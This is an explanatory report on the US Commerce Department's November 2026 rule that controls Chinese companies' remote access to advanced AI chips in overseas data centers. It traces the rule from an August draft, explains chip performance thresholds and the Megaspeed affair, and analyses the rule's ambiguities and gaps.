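# US export controls on Chinese access to remote AI servers: the August 2026 draft and the November 2026 rule

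## How US chip export controls work, and what renting leaves out

US export controls limit which foreign companies may obtain the most advanced artificial intelligence chips. Since November 2026, they also limit which companies may use those chips over a network, a practice known as remote access. In late August 2026, the news outlet The Information reported that the Trump administration was drafting controls on remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, released the resulting rule on November 16, and it took effect on November 19.

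### Why AI developers need thousands of chips, and rent them

A large AI model consists of a very long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly to improve the model's predictions, and nearly all of the computation is multiplication and addition. Suppose a training run takes 10²⁶ such operations. An Nvidia H100, a data center chip from 2022, performs at best about 10¹⁵ a second, so a single chip would need more than 3,000 years. Twenty thousand H100s would need about two months at full speed, and longer in practice because real clusters run well below full speed. The chips must also exchange results constantly, so developers connect them with very fast links. Answering one request with a finished model takes far less computation than training, but a service with millions of users receives enough requests at once to occupy thousands of chips.

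Many developers rent AI servers instead of buying them. An operator buys, houses, powers and cools the servers, and customers pay for time on them. A customer can log in from anywhere, upload code and data, run the job and download the result. The industry calls this infrastructure as a service, and a contract may cover one chip for an hour or a whole cluster for years. Renting is an old practice, but Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, argue that it has become more strategically important because rented clusters are now powerful enough to support the development of leading models. A company can therefore build such a model without importing any chips.

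### What counts as an export

BIS enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The rules also apply far outside the United States. According to BIS's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country)* (2015), they cover anything made in the United States, foreign products with more than a set share of controlled American content, and some foreign products that derive from American technology. The last category is important here because Nvidia has its leading chips made in Taiwan. An American item remains subject to the rules no matter how many times it is resold.

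Sellers can export most items under the EAR without a license. To find out whether an item needs one, the seller looks up its classification number on the Commerce Control List, then checks the destination, the user and the intended use. Any of these can trigger a license requirement. Lawyers call a requirement triggered by the intended use an end-use control, and the main provision of the November rule is one.

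A license requirement applies to one of three acts. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) gives the first meaning of an export as "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States". A reexport is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer happens within one foreign country. A supplier that ships a server from California to Malaysia exports it. If the buyer then sends it to Indonesia, that is a reexport, and if the buyer sells it to another buyer in Kuala Lumpur, that is an in-country transfer.

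The definition of export covers shipping goods abroad and giving a foreigner inside the United States access to controlled technology or source code. It does not mention letting someone run a program on a chip that stays where it is.

The wording on in-country transfers is looser. The 2015 guidance described a shipment, transmission or release from one person to another. BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016) instead defines the act as "a change in end use or end user", which could happen without the server being moved. The November rule relies on this broader definition. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a foreign data center that imported its chips for other customers needs a license once it starts supplying large amounts of computing to Chinese companies.

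### Which chips, and which customers

The controlled items are advanced AI chips, listed under 3A090 on the control list, and computers that contain them, listed under 4A090. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds several related entries for other equipment of the same performance, along with associated software and technology. The remote access control does not cover high-bandwidth memory, which has its own line within 3A090. The rule uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" because a recent executive order changed the government's term, but the chips are the same.

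To decide whether a chip is advanced, the EAR use a measure of computing power, total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Manufacturers count that as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip multiplies. The formula's result is therefore the manufacturer's figure for trillions of operations per second times the bit length. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

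Under the EAR, only "dense" operations count toward TPP. Nvidia's headline speeds are often doubled on the assumption that the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zeros. For the server version of the H100, Nvidia specifies about 989 trillion dense operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the chip's TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. Using 8-bit numbers gives the same TPP, because the chip processes them twice as fast.

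The H200, a later Nvidia chip, has the same TPP because it pairs the same processor with faster memory. A January 2026 tariff on chips of this class gives a rough check on that TPP. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) says one of the tariff's two brackets covers chips with a TPP of 14,000 to 17,500 and memory bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes per second. The H200, with a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, fits this bracket.

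A TPP of 4,800 is enough by itself to put a chip under 3A090. Weaker chips can also fall under it if their performance per unit of area is high enough. According to the copy of the EAR at CustomsMobile, license applicants must sum the TPP of every chip in an item, which gives about 127,000 for a server with eight H100s. The November rule sums TPP the same way across whole data centers, with a threshold of 12 million.

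Licensing then depends on the customer. Country Group D:5 is the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. Macau is not on the list, so the chip rules name it separately. The license requirement has applied to companies as well as countries since November 17, 2023, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A business with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau needs a license for these chips wherever it operates.

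For about a year, many exporters were unsure whether the headquarters requirement still applied. Holland & Knight (2026) trace the doubt to the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's worldwide chip licensing system of January 2025. That rule had moved the requirement to a different section of the EAR, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. In guidance dated May 31, 2026, BIS (2026) said the requirement still applied because it predated the AI Diffusion Rule. A Chinese company therefore cannot avoid the license by having its foreign subsidiary place the order.

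### Chip sales to China since October 2022

BIS imposed the first broad controls on AI chips for China in October 2022. A year later, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it explained that models trained on such chips could improve the design and use of weapons and surveillance systems. The controls covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, so Nvidia designed the A800 and H800. According to Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), Nvidia slowed the links between these chips to 400 gigabytes per second; the Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. In October 2023 BIS revised the controls to use TPP and performance density, which brought the A800 and H800 under them, and extended the license requirement to many countries beyond China. Nvidia then designed the much weaker H20. In 2025 the Trump administration required a license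 for the H20, then in August approved sales on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. In December, according to Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the far stronger H200, again in exchange for payment. The rule that implemented this took effect on January 15, 2026. BIS had applied a presumption of denial, which means it refuses a license by default, but the rule introduced case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

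Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), an exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any American order. The total computing power of a product that it sends to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment on US soil, and Tang and Tran point out that bringing the chips into the country also exposes them to a 25% import tariff. Chinese authorities had reservations too. Mayer Brown noted reports in January that customs officials had temporarily stopped clearing H200s.

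Several of the conditions concern remote access. The exporter must tell BIS how the buyer will screen its own customers, and must list any intended remote users that are based or have a parent company in China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Belarus or Venezuela. It must also confirm that no military user or blacklisted party will be able to log in. A buyer that rents out the chips needs BIS's agreement to pass the weights of models trained on them to users who were not disclosed in the application.

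BIS was already regulating who could log in to a chip ten months before the November rule. But it did so only for chips it had licensed for China, so a server in a third country that needed no license carried no such conditions. Oddly, the January rule also let a Chinese company apply for H200s at home and have its case considered on the merits, while its subsidiary in Malaysia still faced a presumption of denial.

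### One server in Malaysia

If a company in Shenzhen orders a server with eight Nvidia B200s for delivery there, BIS will presumably refuse the license. The B200 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation and has a TPP of about 36,000, well above the ceiling in the January rule. If the company's Malaysian subsidiary orders the server for a building near Kuala Lumpur, the headquarters requirement applies and BIS will presumably refuse again.

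A Malaysian-owned data center company, by contrast, could import the same server without a license until November 19, 2026, because Malaysia was outside the country groups that the 2023 controls covered and BIS was not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. It could then rent the server to the company in Shenzhen, whose engineers would log in, train a model and download the weights. The rental would not move any chips across a border or change their owner, and BIS had advised in earlier opinions that renting out computing power is not exporting. The download did not give the government a legal basis to intervene either, because the control list's only entry for model weights came from the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule. The November rule deletes that entry.

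Rented chips are easier to control than owned ones. A cloud provider meters its customers' use in order to bill them, as Tang and Tran observe, and can cut a customer off at any time, whereas a chip that has reached China is hard to trace and harder to recover. But for the length of the contract, a renter gets the same computing as a buyer. In September 2025, the Congressional Research Service still listed third-party computing among the parts of the chip supply chain open to China. When BIS (2026) announced the November rule, it said it aimed to prevent the use of remote computing in third countries to get around the existing restrictions.

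There is now some dispute about how far such arrangements were lawful, because the November rule contains what Morrison Foerster calls "contestable assertions" about past deployments. For future arrangements, the new control depends on scale, and its requirement begins at 12 million TPP. A server with eight B200s has about 288,000 TPP, so a Malaysian data center that already has one, and rents only that server to Chinese customers, remains far below the threshold.

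## From the August 2026 draft to the November rule

The November rule grew out of a failed attempt to license AI chips worldwide, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, a week before leaving office. The Trump administration refused to enforce the Diffusion Rule, went eighteen months without settling on a replacement, and formally rescinded it only in the November rule.

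### The AI Diffusion Rule

Before 2025, sellers of advanced chips needed a license only for certain countries and customers. The AI Diffusion Rule made the license requirement global. A summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, lists three new license exceptions that eased the requirement.

Commentators sorted countries into three tiers. The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, whose own companies could buy chips without a limit. The bottom tier consisted of Macau and the countries in Country Group D:5, for which BIS would continue to refuse licenses by default. The middle tier included nearly every other country, among them India, Switzerland and all five countries for which the November rule now requires licenses: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand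 and Brazil. Each middle-tier country received a quota of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. BIS would normally approve applications until a country had used up its quota, then deny them.

One of the three exceptions gave the top tier its free access. Another covered chips companies needed for design, manufacturing or storage. The last, for small orders, let a buyer from outside the bottom tier take up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license and without using any of its country's quota.

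Large American or allied cloud companies could also apply once for approved status, which let them build data centers in middle-tier countries without a license for each shipment. In return, each company had to keep at least three quarters of its AI computing power in top-tier countries and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country.

None of this made renting an export. The AI Diffusion Rule affected Chinese renters mainly by limiting how many chips anyone could install in the countries where they rented. It also controlled model weights. A developer would have needed a license to send the weights of an unpublished model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to most destinations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* amended the section of the EAR on foreign-made products to extend this control to weights produced abroad with American chips. If the company in Shenzhen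 had trained such a model on rented servers in Malaysia, it would therefore have needed a license to download the weights. The control would not have applied to published weights, however, and many Chinese developers publish theirs.

The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but companies had until May 15 to comply with most of it. On May 13, after protests from chip companies and from governments that objected to their place in the middle tier, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. On the same day, BIS warned suppliers that providing chips or cloud computing to train a model for a company headquartered in a D:5 country could require a license if the supplier knew that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The controls still did not cover ordinary commercial training.

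BIS also promised to replace the AI Diffusion Rule. Until it did, the rule stayed in the published regulations without effect. Morrison Foerster observes that companies could not tell which of the provisions restating older policy still applied. The dispute over the headquarters requirement was one result of this uncertainty.

### Replacements that failed, and a guidance that held

Commerce drafted several narrower rules and shelved them. One would have curbed chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand because officials feared diversion, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026), an article in the technology outlet The Next Web.

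In March 2026 the department again proposed worldwide licensing, with tiered requirements. It withdrew the proposal a little over a week later because the American AI industry objected, the technology site Tom's Hardware reported in August. Worldwide licensing, which would have covered even the chip industry's largest and least controversial buyers, had now failed under two administrations. A rule aimed at Chinese customers would affect far fewer sales.

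On May 31, BIS took the next step without a new regulation, by issuing guidance on the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. News of the guidance spread in June. It closed off buying chips but didn't cover renting them, so renting became more valuable to Chinese developers.

In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model whose benchmark scores came close to those of the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models. A senior White House official publicly accused Moonshot of illegally obtaining Nvidia's best hardware and of using such chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. The first would violate the export controls, but remote use generally did not under the law at the time.

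Stanciuc, relaying a Bloomberg report of August 7, wrote that the official had not coordinated the accusation with Commerce. A few days after the accusation, BIS's enforcement staff began a review and started compiling two lists of countries. The first covered countries where black markets moved restricted chips into China, a routine subject for enforcement staff. The second covered countries where Chinese companies used chips over a network. Because that use was legal, the second list would be of little use to investigators but helpful to anyone drafting a new restriction. It is not publicly known whether the review contributed to the draft.

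The administration's policies were also inconsistent. President Trump had ruled out selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China, yet Chinese companies could rent them abroad. He had allowed sales of the H200 to China, although his own officials said that chip was being smuggled.

### What the August stories reported

The Information first reported the draft in late August, in *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access*. According to the article, a small group inside the government had been working on the draft in the preceding weeks. The article contrasted this work with the administration's 2025 promise to undo Biden's chip controls.

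On August 28, Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* reported, citing The Information, that the rule would target remote access through Thailand and Singapore and that Commerce could show it to trade groups for comment as early as September. Because Tom's Hardware relied on The Information's reporting, the two articles amount to one report of the draft. Neither Commerce nor anyone else had published a text.

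Tom's Hardware also noted doubts about whether Commerce had the authority to issue such a rule. Stanciuc had raised the same doubts three weeks before the draft, arguing that BIS's powers developed around the movement of physical goods. The House had also already passed a bill to give BIS explicit power over remote access.

The phrase "cut-down AI diffusion rule" comes from the Tom's Hardware headline. It fits in that both measures were meant to stop China from benefiting from American chips in third countries, and the draft, as reported, would have done so without quotas or a worldwide license requirement. But the comparison is misleading on the point that mattered most to Chinese developers. The AI Diffusion Rule had limited the supply of chips in a country and left their owner fairly free to choose tenants. The August draft covered less of the world, but it went further in regulating the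 cloud business because it focused on the tenants.

The September consultation probably did not happen in the form that The Information described, though the evidence is indirect. No news report of such a meeting or of a circulated text seems to have appeared. *Mind the Gap* (Powers 2026), published on November 9 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, described Commerce as "engaging less with industry" while it concentrated on enforcement. When the rule came out a week later, Morrison Foerster, whose clients include the kinds of companies it affects, judged that some of its changes were generally expected and others were not. Commerce may still have consulted a few companies in private, but if it did, the text did not circulate widely.

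By November 12 the rule was close to release. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* cited two people familiar with the process and suggested that the rule could help the department answer its critics, who by then were talking about a company called Megaspeed.

### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed International is a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centers in Southeast Asia, including some in Malaysia. US officials suspect that it also diverted advanced Nvidia chips to China. Diversion was already illegal, and the August draft was meant to stop rentals like Megaspeed's.

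The Commerce and Justice departments gave the fullest public chronology of the Megaspeed case in a joint statement on the evening of November 16. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026), an Associated Press report, summarizes the statement. Commerce opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list. Commerce agents and Singaporean police then inspected Megaspeed's sites and interviewed Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman who used to lead the company. The Justice Department later took charge of the criminal investigation. In the statement, the departments promised to pursue "any criminal conduct that may have occurred".

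Two other governments confirmed inquiries in the week before the rule. Singapore said it had investigated possible false declarations about servers that passed through the country to Malaysia and may have gone on to another destination. Malaysia said it was examining whether companies had reexported chips from the country and, if so, whether they had followed Malaysian law. The Singaporean case does not depend on US export controls, because a false customs declaration is an offense under Singaporean law.

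Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, resigned as chief executive on November 12 after scrutiny of his personal ties to Alice Huang. A limit on overseas data centers appeared four days later. Nvidia is the largest supplier of the chips that the rule controls, and Stanciuc had predicted in August that the company would fight any such limit.

That same week the affair became a dispute inside the cabinet. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, which put pressure on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The joint statement was partly a reply to Bessent, and it showed that Commerce had been investigating for two years. But it did not fully answer his complaint, which was about restrictions. The only restriction in the chronology was Nvidia's own decision to stop selling, which did not bind other suppliers. On November 16 Trump acknowledged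 the tension between the departments. He suggested that Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, and said he understood both sides.

In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, an article for the government technology site Nextgov, Dille (2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal. It was the first to come out after Jensen Huang's resignation, but the scandal cannot have been its origin, because a draft existed in August and The Information reported that the rule was in its final stages by the day he stepped down. The scandal may well have affected the timing, since Commerce had let earlier drafts lapse and would have found another delay hard to explain in mid-November.

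### The release on November 16

BIS put the rule on public display on Monday, November 16, although its press release is dated the day before. Trump left for Asia that Monday, expecting to meet the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, for the third time that year, during what Tang described as a fragile trade truce. If Commerce had been holding back on Megaspeed to protect that truce, the administration was now risking it just before the meeting. Officials have not explained the timing, but the administration may have wanted the rule in place before the talks so that Xi could not present it as a breach of whatever the two men agreed.

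The rule took effect when it was published in the Federal Register on November 19. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies on a large scale must obtain a license within 90 days. Early reports disagreed about when the rule would begin to apply. Tang wrote that it took effect immediately, while Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) described the 90 days as a delay before it took effect.

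In the press release, BIS also stated, unusually, that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy, had ordered the rule and written it. Other departments routinely comment on export control rules, but BIS normally drafts them, and it has the specialists in chips and licensing. Treasury's field is financial sanctions. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

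The sentence can be read as crediting Treasury or as declining responsibility, and the second reading is plausible after a week of public argument between the two departments. It also fits poorly with The Information's report, four days before the release, that Commerce was finalizing the rule. Treasury and the council may have taken over a text that Commerce had begun, or written their own while Commerce handled the formal steps. Whoever wrote it, the rule is legally BIS's, because it amends BIS's regulations and BIS will issue the licenses. Companies will therefore be asking what its provisions mean of an agency that has publicly said it did not write them.

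### The draft and the rule compared

The November rule has been published, but the August draft is known only from a few sentences of press reporting, so a provision missing from those reports may still have been in the draft.

| | August draft, as reported | November rule |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | A small group inside the government | Treasury and the National Security Council, according to BIS |
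| Remote access | Chinese use of chips through Thailand and Singapore | Data centers in any country that supply large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau |
| Chip shipments | No new limits reported | Licenses for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for US-headquartered companies |
| Chip manufacturing | Not mentioned | Stricter checks on foundries and packagers that handle advanced chips for certain foreign designers |
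| AI Diffusion Rule | In the regulations, unenforced | Mostly rescinded |
| Industry comment | Trade groups to see a text from September | Public comment until January 19, 2027, with the rule already in force |
| Legal authority | In doubt | Asserted by BIS, still disputed |

The largest change is geographical. The final rule applies based on who the customer is, wherever the servers are. If it had named only Thailand and Singapore, a Chinese developer could have avoided it by moving its contracts to Malaysia or Brazil. The rule also covers shipments and chip manufacturing, which makes it less "cut-down" than the measure Tom's Hardware described. Middle-tier countries had complained about needing licenses under the AI Diffusion Rule, and five of them now need licenses again, this time without a quota and under a rule that is being enforced.

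The rescission is incomplete. BIS removed the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights and most of its exceptions. Morrison Foerster points out that it kept the exception for chips that companies need for design and manufacturing, as well as the worldwide scope of the provision that brings foreign-made advanced chips under American jurisdiction. A control on data centers in every country depends on that scope, because most of the chips in them are made in Taiwan.

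## What the rule demands of data centers that serve Chinese companies

The November rule adds § 744.24 to the EAR. Under this section, the need for a license depends on who a data center's customers are. Renting out computing power is still not an export in itself, but a supplier now needs a license to send covered chips to a data center that provides a large amount of computing to Chinese companies. A data center that already has the chips needs a license before it starts providing that much. The Chinese customer does not have to apply for one. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's summary, concludes that the rule narrows BIS's earlier position on cloud computing but does not entirely reverse it.

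### Which suppliers need a license

The control covers the advanced chips and servers under 3A090 and 4A090, as well as some related entries. Morrison Foerster gives 5A002.z and 5A992.z as examples. These two entries cover equipment that the control list classifies mainly as encryption products but that is as powerful as the chips in 3A090. Without them, a supplier could argue that a server that encrypts data, as many do, belonged in a less strict part of the list.

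Depending on the sale, the party that needs the license may be Nvidia, a server manufacturer in Taiwan, a distributor in Singapore or the owner of the data center. Each needs one only if it has "knowledge" that the chips will go to a data center of this kind. Under the EAR, a supplier has knowledge if it is certain of a fact or aware that the fact is highly probable, and the government can infer that awareness if the supplier deliberately avoids the facts. If a company that advertises its servers to Chinese AI developers places a large order, the distributor therefore cannot protect itself by not asking who the tenants will be.

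Morrison Foerster adds that the test applies at the time of the transaction. A supplier that checked carefully and found no Chinese tenants should therefore not be liable if the operator signs one a year later. By then, the operator is the party that needs a license.

The threshold measures how much computing a data center supplies to Chinese companies, so once a data center is above it, even a single replacement server needs a license. This seems to be true whichever customer the server is for. BIS describes the control as covering chips destined for "use in data centers" that supply Chinese companies on this scale, which, read literally, includes a server set aside for a Japanese bank. This may be why Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing they provide to covered customers from the rest.

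### Which customers count

A covered customer is a company that is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is. BIS already used this test for companies that buy chips, and it calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". The place of incorporation doesn't matter, so the definition includes the many large Chinese technology companies, such as Alibaba and Tencent, that are incorporated in the Cayman Islands.

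Where users are located also doesn't affect whether a customer is covered. An American company does not become covered because its researchers log in from Beijing, and a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore is covered even if all its engineers live there.

The control applies to "direct or indirect access", so an operator that rents its servers to a Singaporean reseller must count whatever the reseller passes on to Chinese companies. BIS also refers to computing provided "to or for" such companies. The word "for" probably extends the control to a contractor outside China that trains a model on a Chinese client's behalf, since the client would benefit from the chips without logging in.

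BIS expects data centers and chip exporters to investigate their customers thoroughly and find out whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau owns part of a customer or controls it, even through other companies. This is broader than the license requirement. If a Chinese investor holds 15% of a Malaysian startup, the startup's ultimate parent is not Chinese, so the stake alone does not make it a covered customer. The operator should still find out about the stake, because a minority holding can come with control and the investor may later buy the rest.

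### How many chips make 12 million TPP

The license requirement begins when a data center provides covered customers with a total of more than 12 million TPP. Only computing provided to covered customers counts, so a data center with 50,000 chips that rents 500 H100s to Chinese companies is below the threshold.

According to Nvidia's specifications, an H100 has a TPP of about 15,830, so 12 million TPP is equivalent to about 758 H100s. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is a rack of 72 Blackwell chips linked to work almost as one machine. Nvidia advertises 360,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the rack. The dense rate is half that, and multiplying it by 16 gives the rack a TPP of 2.88 million, or 40,000 per chip.

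| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips in 12 million TPP | Whole units that fit under the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | about 15,830 | about 758 | 94 servers of eight chips |
| B200 | about 36,000 | about 333 | 41 servers of eight chips |
| GB200 in an NVL72 rack | about 40,000 | 300 | 4 racks of 72 chips |

Four racks total 11.5 million TPP, and five total 14.4 million. An installation of this size is small by industry standards. It would fit in one room but would need liquid cooling and about half a megawatt of power.

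A cluster at the threshold, 758 H100s, is still enough to train a capable model slowly. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model, published in December 2024, put the full training at 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. A cluster of 758 chips of either kind would need about 3,680 hours, or 153 days, to supply the same computing. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, about 2.7 times the threshold, which works out at 57 days. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $5.6 million on either cluster.

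The comparison makes the smaller cluster look somewhat more capable than it is. DeepSeek's figure covers only the final training of V3, not the earlier research and experiments, which also used chips. V3 is also two years old. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size the AI Diffusion Rule used to decide which models to control, would take 758 H100s more than four years at full speed. BIS says it wants to keep Chinese companies from computing power at a level "that can be used for training or running of advanced SI models". The threshold does this for the largest models, but it still allows a patient developer to train a model like V3.

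A Chinese company can obtain more computing without putting a data center over the threshold by renting fewer chips for longer, because TPP measures speed and the length of a contract does not count toward the total. A company that rents 750 H100s for three years receives nine times as much computing as one that rents 3,000 for a month, yet only the one-month contract puts the data center over the threshold.

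The threshold counts chips the same way whether they are used to train a model or to run a finished one. A Chinese company that runs a chatbot for customers in Indonesia, for example, may need thousands of chips just to answer their requests, and those chips count toward the threshold.

### Each customer, or all of them together?

Suppose a data center rents 400 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies. Each company has about 6.3 million TPP, and together they have 12.7 million. Whether the operator needs a license depends on whether the threshold of 12 million TPP applies to each customer separately or to all covered customers combined.

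The published summaries differ on whether they describe computing power provided to one company or to several. Wiley refers to "an entity" and EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026) to "a company", and the singular suggests a separate count for each company. Morrison Foerster and Stan both write "companies". The inconsistency comes from BIS, whose explanation of the rule uses "an entity" when describing § 744.24(a)(1) but "companies" in its summary and in the passages on later changes of use and on existing data centers.

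The singular is weak evidence that each company is counted separately. American legal drafters commonly use the singular to include the plural, and a federal statute makes that the default reading for acts of Congress. The threshold itself is better evidence. According to Morrison Foerster, the control applies when access exceeds 12 million TPP "at a single data center" or across linked ones, so the total is counted by facility. Separate counts would also have a strange result, because a data center could rent 750 H100s to each of twenty Chinese companies, 15,000 chips in all, and never need a license. It would be hard to deny that this data center supplied "significant volumes of compute to companies" from China, which is how BIS describes the target in its summary.

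There is also a case for counting each company's chips separately. BIS is worried about the training of advanced models, and twenty unrelated companies with 750 chips each cannot train a model that needs 15,000. A separate count would fit that concern better and would spare operators with many small customers.

On balance, the combined count is the better reading, but BIS's wording leaves some doubt. Morrison Foerster names the threshold and how to count toward it as key issues for companies to raise in their comments. An operator that counts its Chinese customers together is safe on either reading.

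### Linked sites and changes of use

The rule adds linked data centers together, because an operator could otherwise avoid the limit by dividing its servers among several buildings. By Morrison Foerster's definition, sites are linked if a network lets them work "as a unified whole", pooling their equipment, dividing jobs among themselves and keeping copies of the same data. The connection can be purely digital. If an operator has three linked data centers around Johor Bahru and rents Chinese companies 300 H100s in each, its total is 900 chips, or 14.2 million TPP.

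An ordinary internet connection should not be enough to link two sites under this definition, since practically every data center has one. A large cloud company is a harder case because it may routinely move customers' work between regions and keep copies of their data in several countries. Its facilities could count as one data center, and then a few dozen chips rented to Chinese customers at each of many sites could together trigger a license requirement for all of them.

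The rule adds up chips across an operator's sites but not across a customer's contracts with different operators. A Chinese developer could rent 750 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators without putting any of them over the threshold. It could not easily use all 7,500 chips for one training run, because chips in different places exchange results slowly, but they would be adequate for separate experiments or for answering users' requests. If the developer connected them into one system, the data centers might become linked under the definition, though it is hard to see how any one operator would know.

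The control also applies after chips are delivered. If a data center later starts supplying Chinese companies above the threshold, BIS requires a license from its owner, its operator or whichever other party makes the transfer. This applies even to an operator that had no part in the original purchase, so the chips remain under the control if the building is sold with its servers inside. An operator leasing 700 H100s to Chinese companies would cross the threshold by leasing them 60 more.

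The rule is less clear about takeovers. If a Chinese company buys a Singaporean startup that rents 1,000 H100s, the startup immediately becomes a covered customer, even though its contract and servers stay the same. BIS refers to a data center that "starts providing" computing to covered companies, and the operator would arguably have started on the day of the takeover. A prudent operator would have its tenants agree to report any change of ownership in advance.

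### Why a small American share does not help

The EAR normally don't apply to a foreign-made product that contains only a little controlled American content. Under this *de minimis* allowance, the limit for most destinations is 25% of the product's value. A foreign-made computing system worth $100 million, with $20 million of controlled American parts, would ordinarily fall outside American jurisdiction.

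The new control removes this allowance. Morrison Foerster calls it a "see-through" provision because a covered American chip remains subject to the license requirement even when it is part of a foreign product or mixed with foreign equipment. A reexporter that knows the chip is going to a data center above the threshold cannot rely on the 25% limit. The change makes sense because a percentage of value is a poor measure of computing power. A large system could contain thousands of controlled chips and still fall below 25% if its other equipment were expensive enough. For chips made in Taiwan, the EAR have a separate provision on foreign products derived from American technology, and it does not depend on a percentage.

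### Data centers in the United States

BIS says the control applies to data centers "wherever located", but elsewhere in the same document it refers to "overseas" and "foreign" data centers. Stan wrote that suppliers need a license for a data center "anywhere", and EconoTimes used "worldwide" in its headline.

Each of the three acts that can require a license ends with the chips in a foreign country, so sending a server to Virginia, whether from Texas or Taiwan, is not one of them. A data center in the United States can therefore receive covered chips and rent them to a company in Shenzhen without a license under § 744.24, whatever the scale. The phrase "wherever located" still matters for data centers abroad, because it means that one in Britain or Japan gets no exemption for being in an allied country.

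If an American cloud company runs facilities in Virginia and Johor as a unified whole and rents 500 H100s to Chinese customers at each, the Virginia chips may count toward the total that decides whether the Johor site needs a license. The definition Morrison Foerster gives has no exception for sites in the United States.

As a result, a Chinese company can now rent more computing without a license in Virginia than in Malaysia. But other controls, such as those on support for foreign military intelligence, still apply to American operators, and the US government can inspect data centers at home much more easily than abroad.

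### The exemption for recommendation systems

The license requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", which are programs that choose which products, videos or posts to show each user. BIS gives online retailers and social media companies as examples. It exempts these systems on the grounds that they do not pose the same threat to national security. Chinese companies such as ByteDance, the developer of TikTok, run recommendation systems for hundreds of millions of people outside China, and servers near those users make the service faster. Without the exemption, the rule would have affected a lot of computing unrelated to advanced AI models.

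The exemption depends on how the chips are used, and the same cluster can rank videos during the day and train a language model at night. Recommendation systems and language models have also become harder to tell apart, because developers increasingly build them from the same components. A shopping assistant that talks to customers and suggests products could plausibly be described as either.

When a customer mixes exempt and non-exempt uses, it is unclear which chips count toward the threshold. Suppose a Chinese company rents 5,000 H100s for recommendations and 500 for a chatbot in the same data center. The operator needs no license if only the 500 chatbot chips count, because they are below the threshold, but all 5,500 together are more than seven times the threshold. BIS says that the license requirement "will not apply" to recommendation systems, which suggests that the chips running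 them don't count. An operator relying on this would want a contract that keeps the two uses on separate machines.

### How BIS will judge applications

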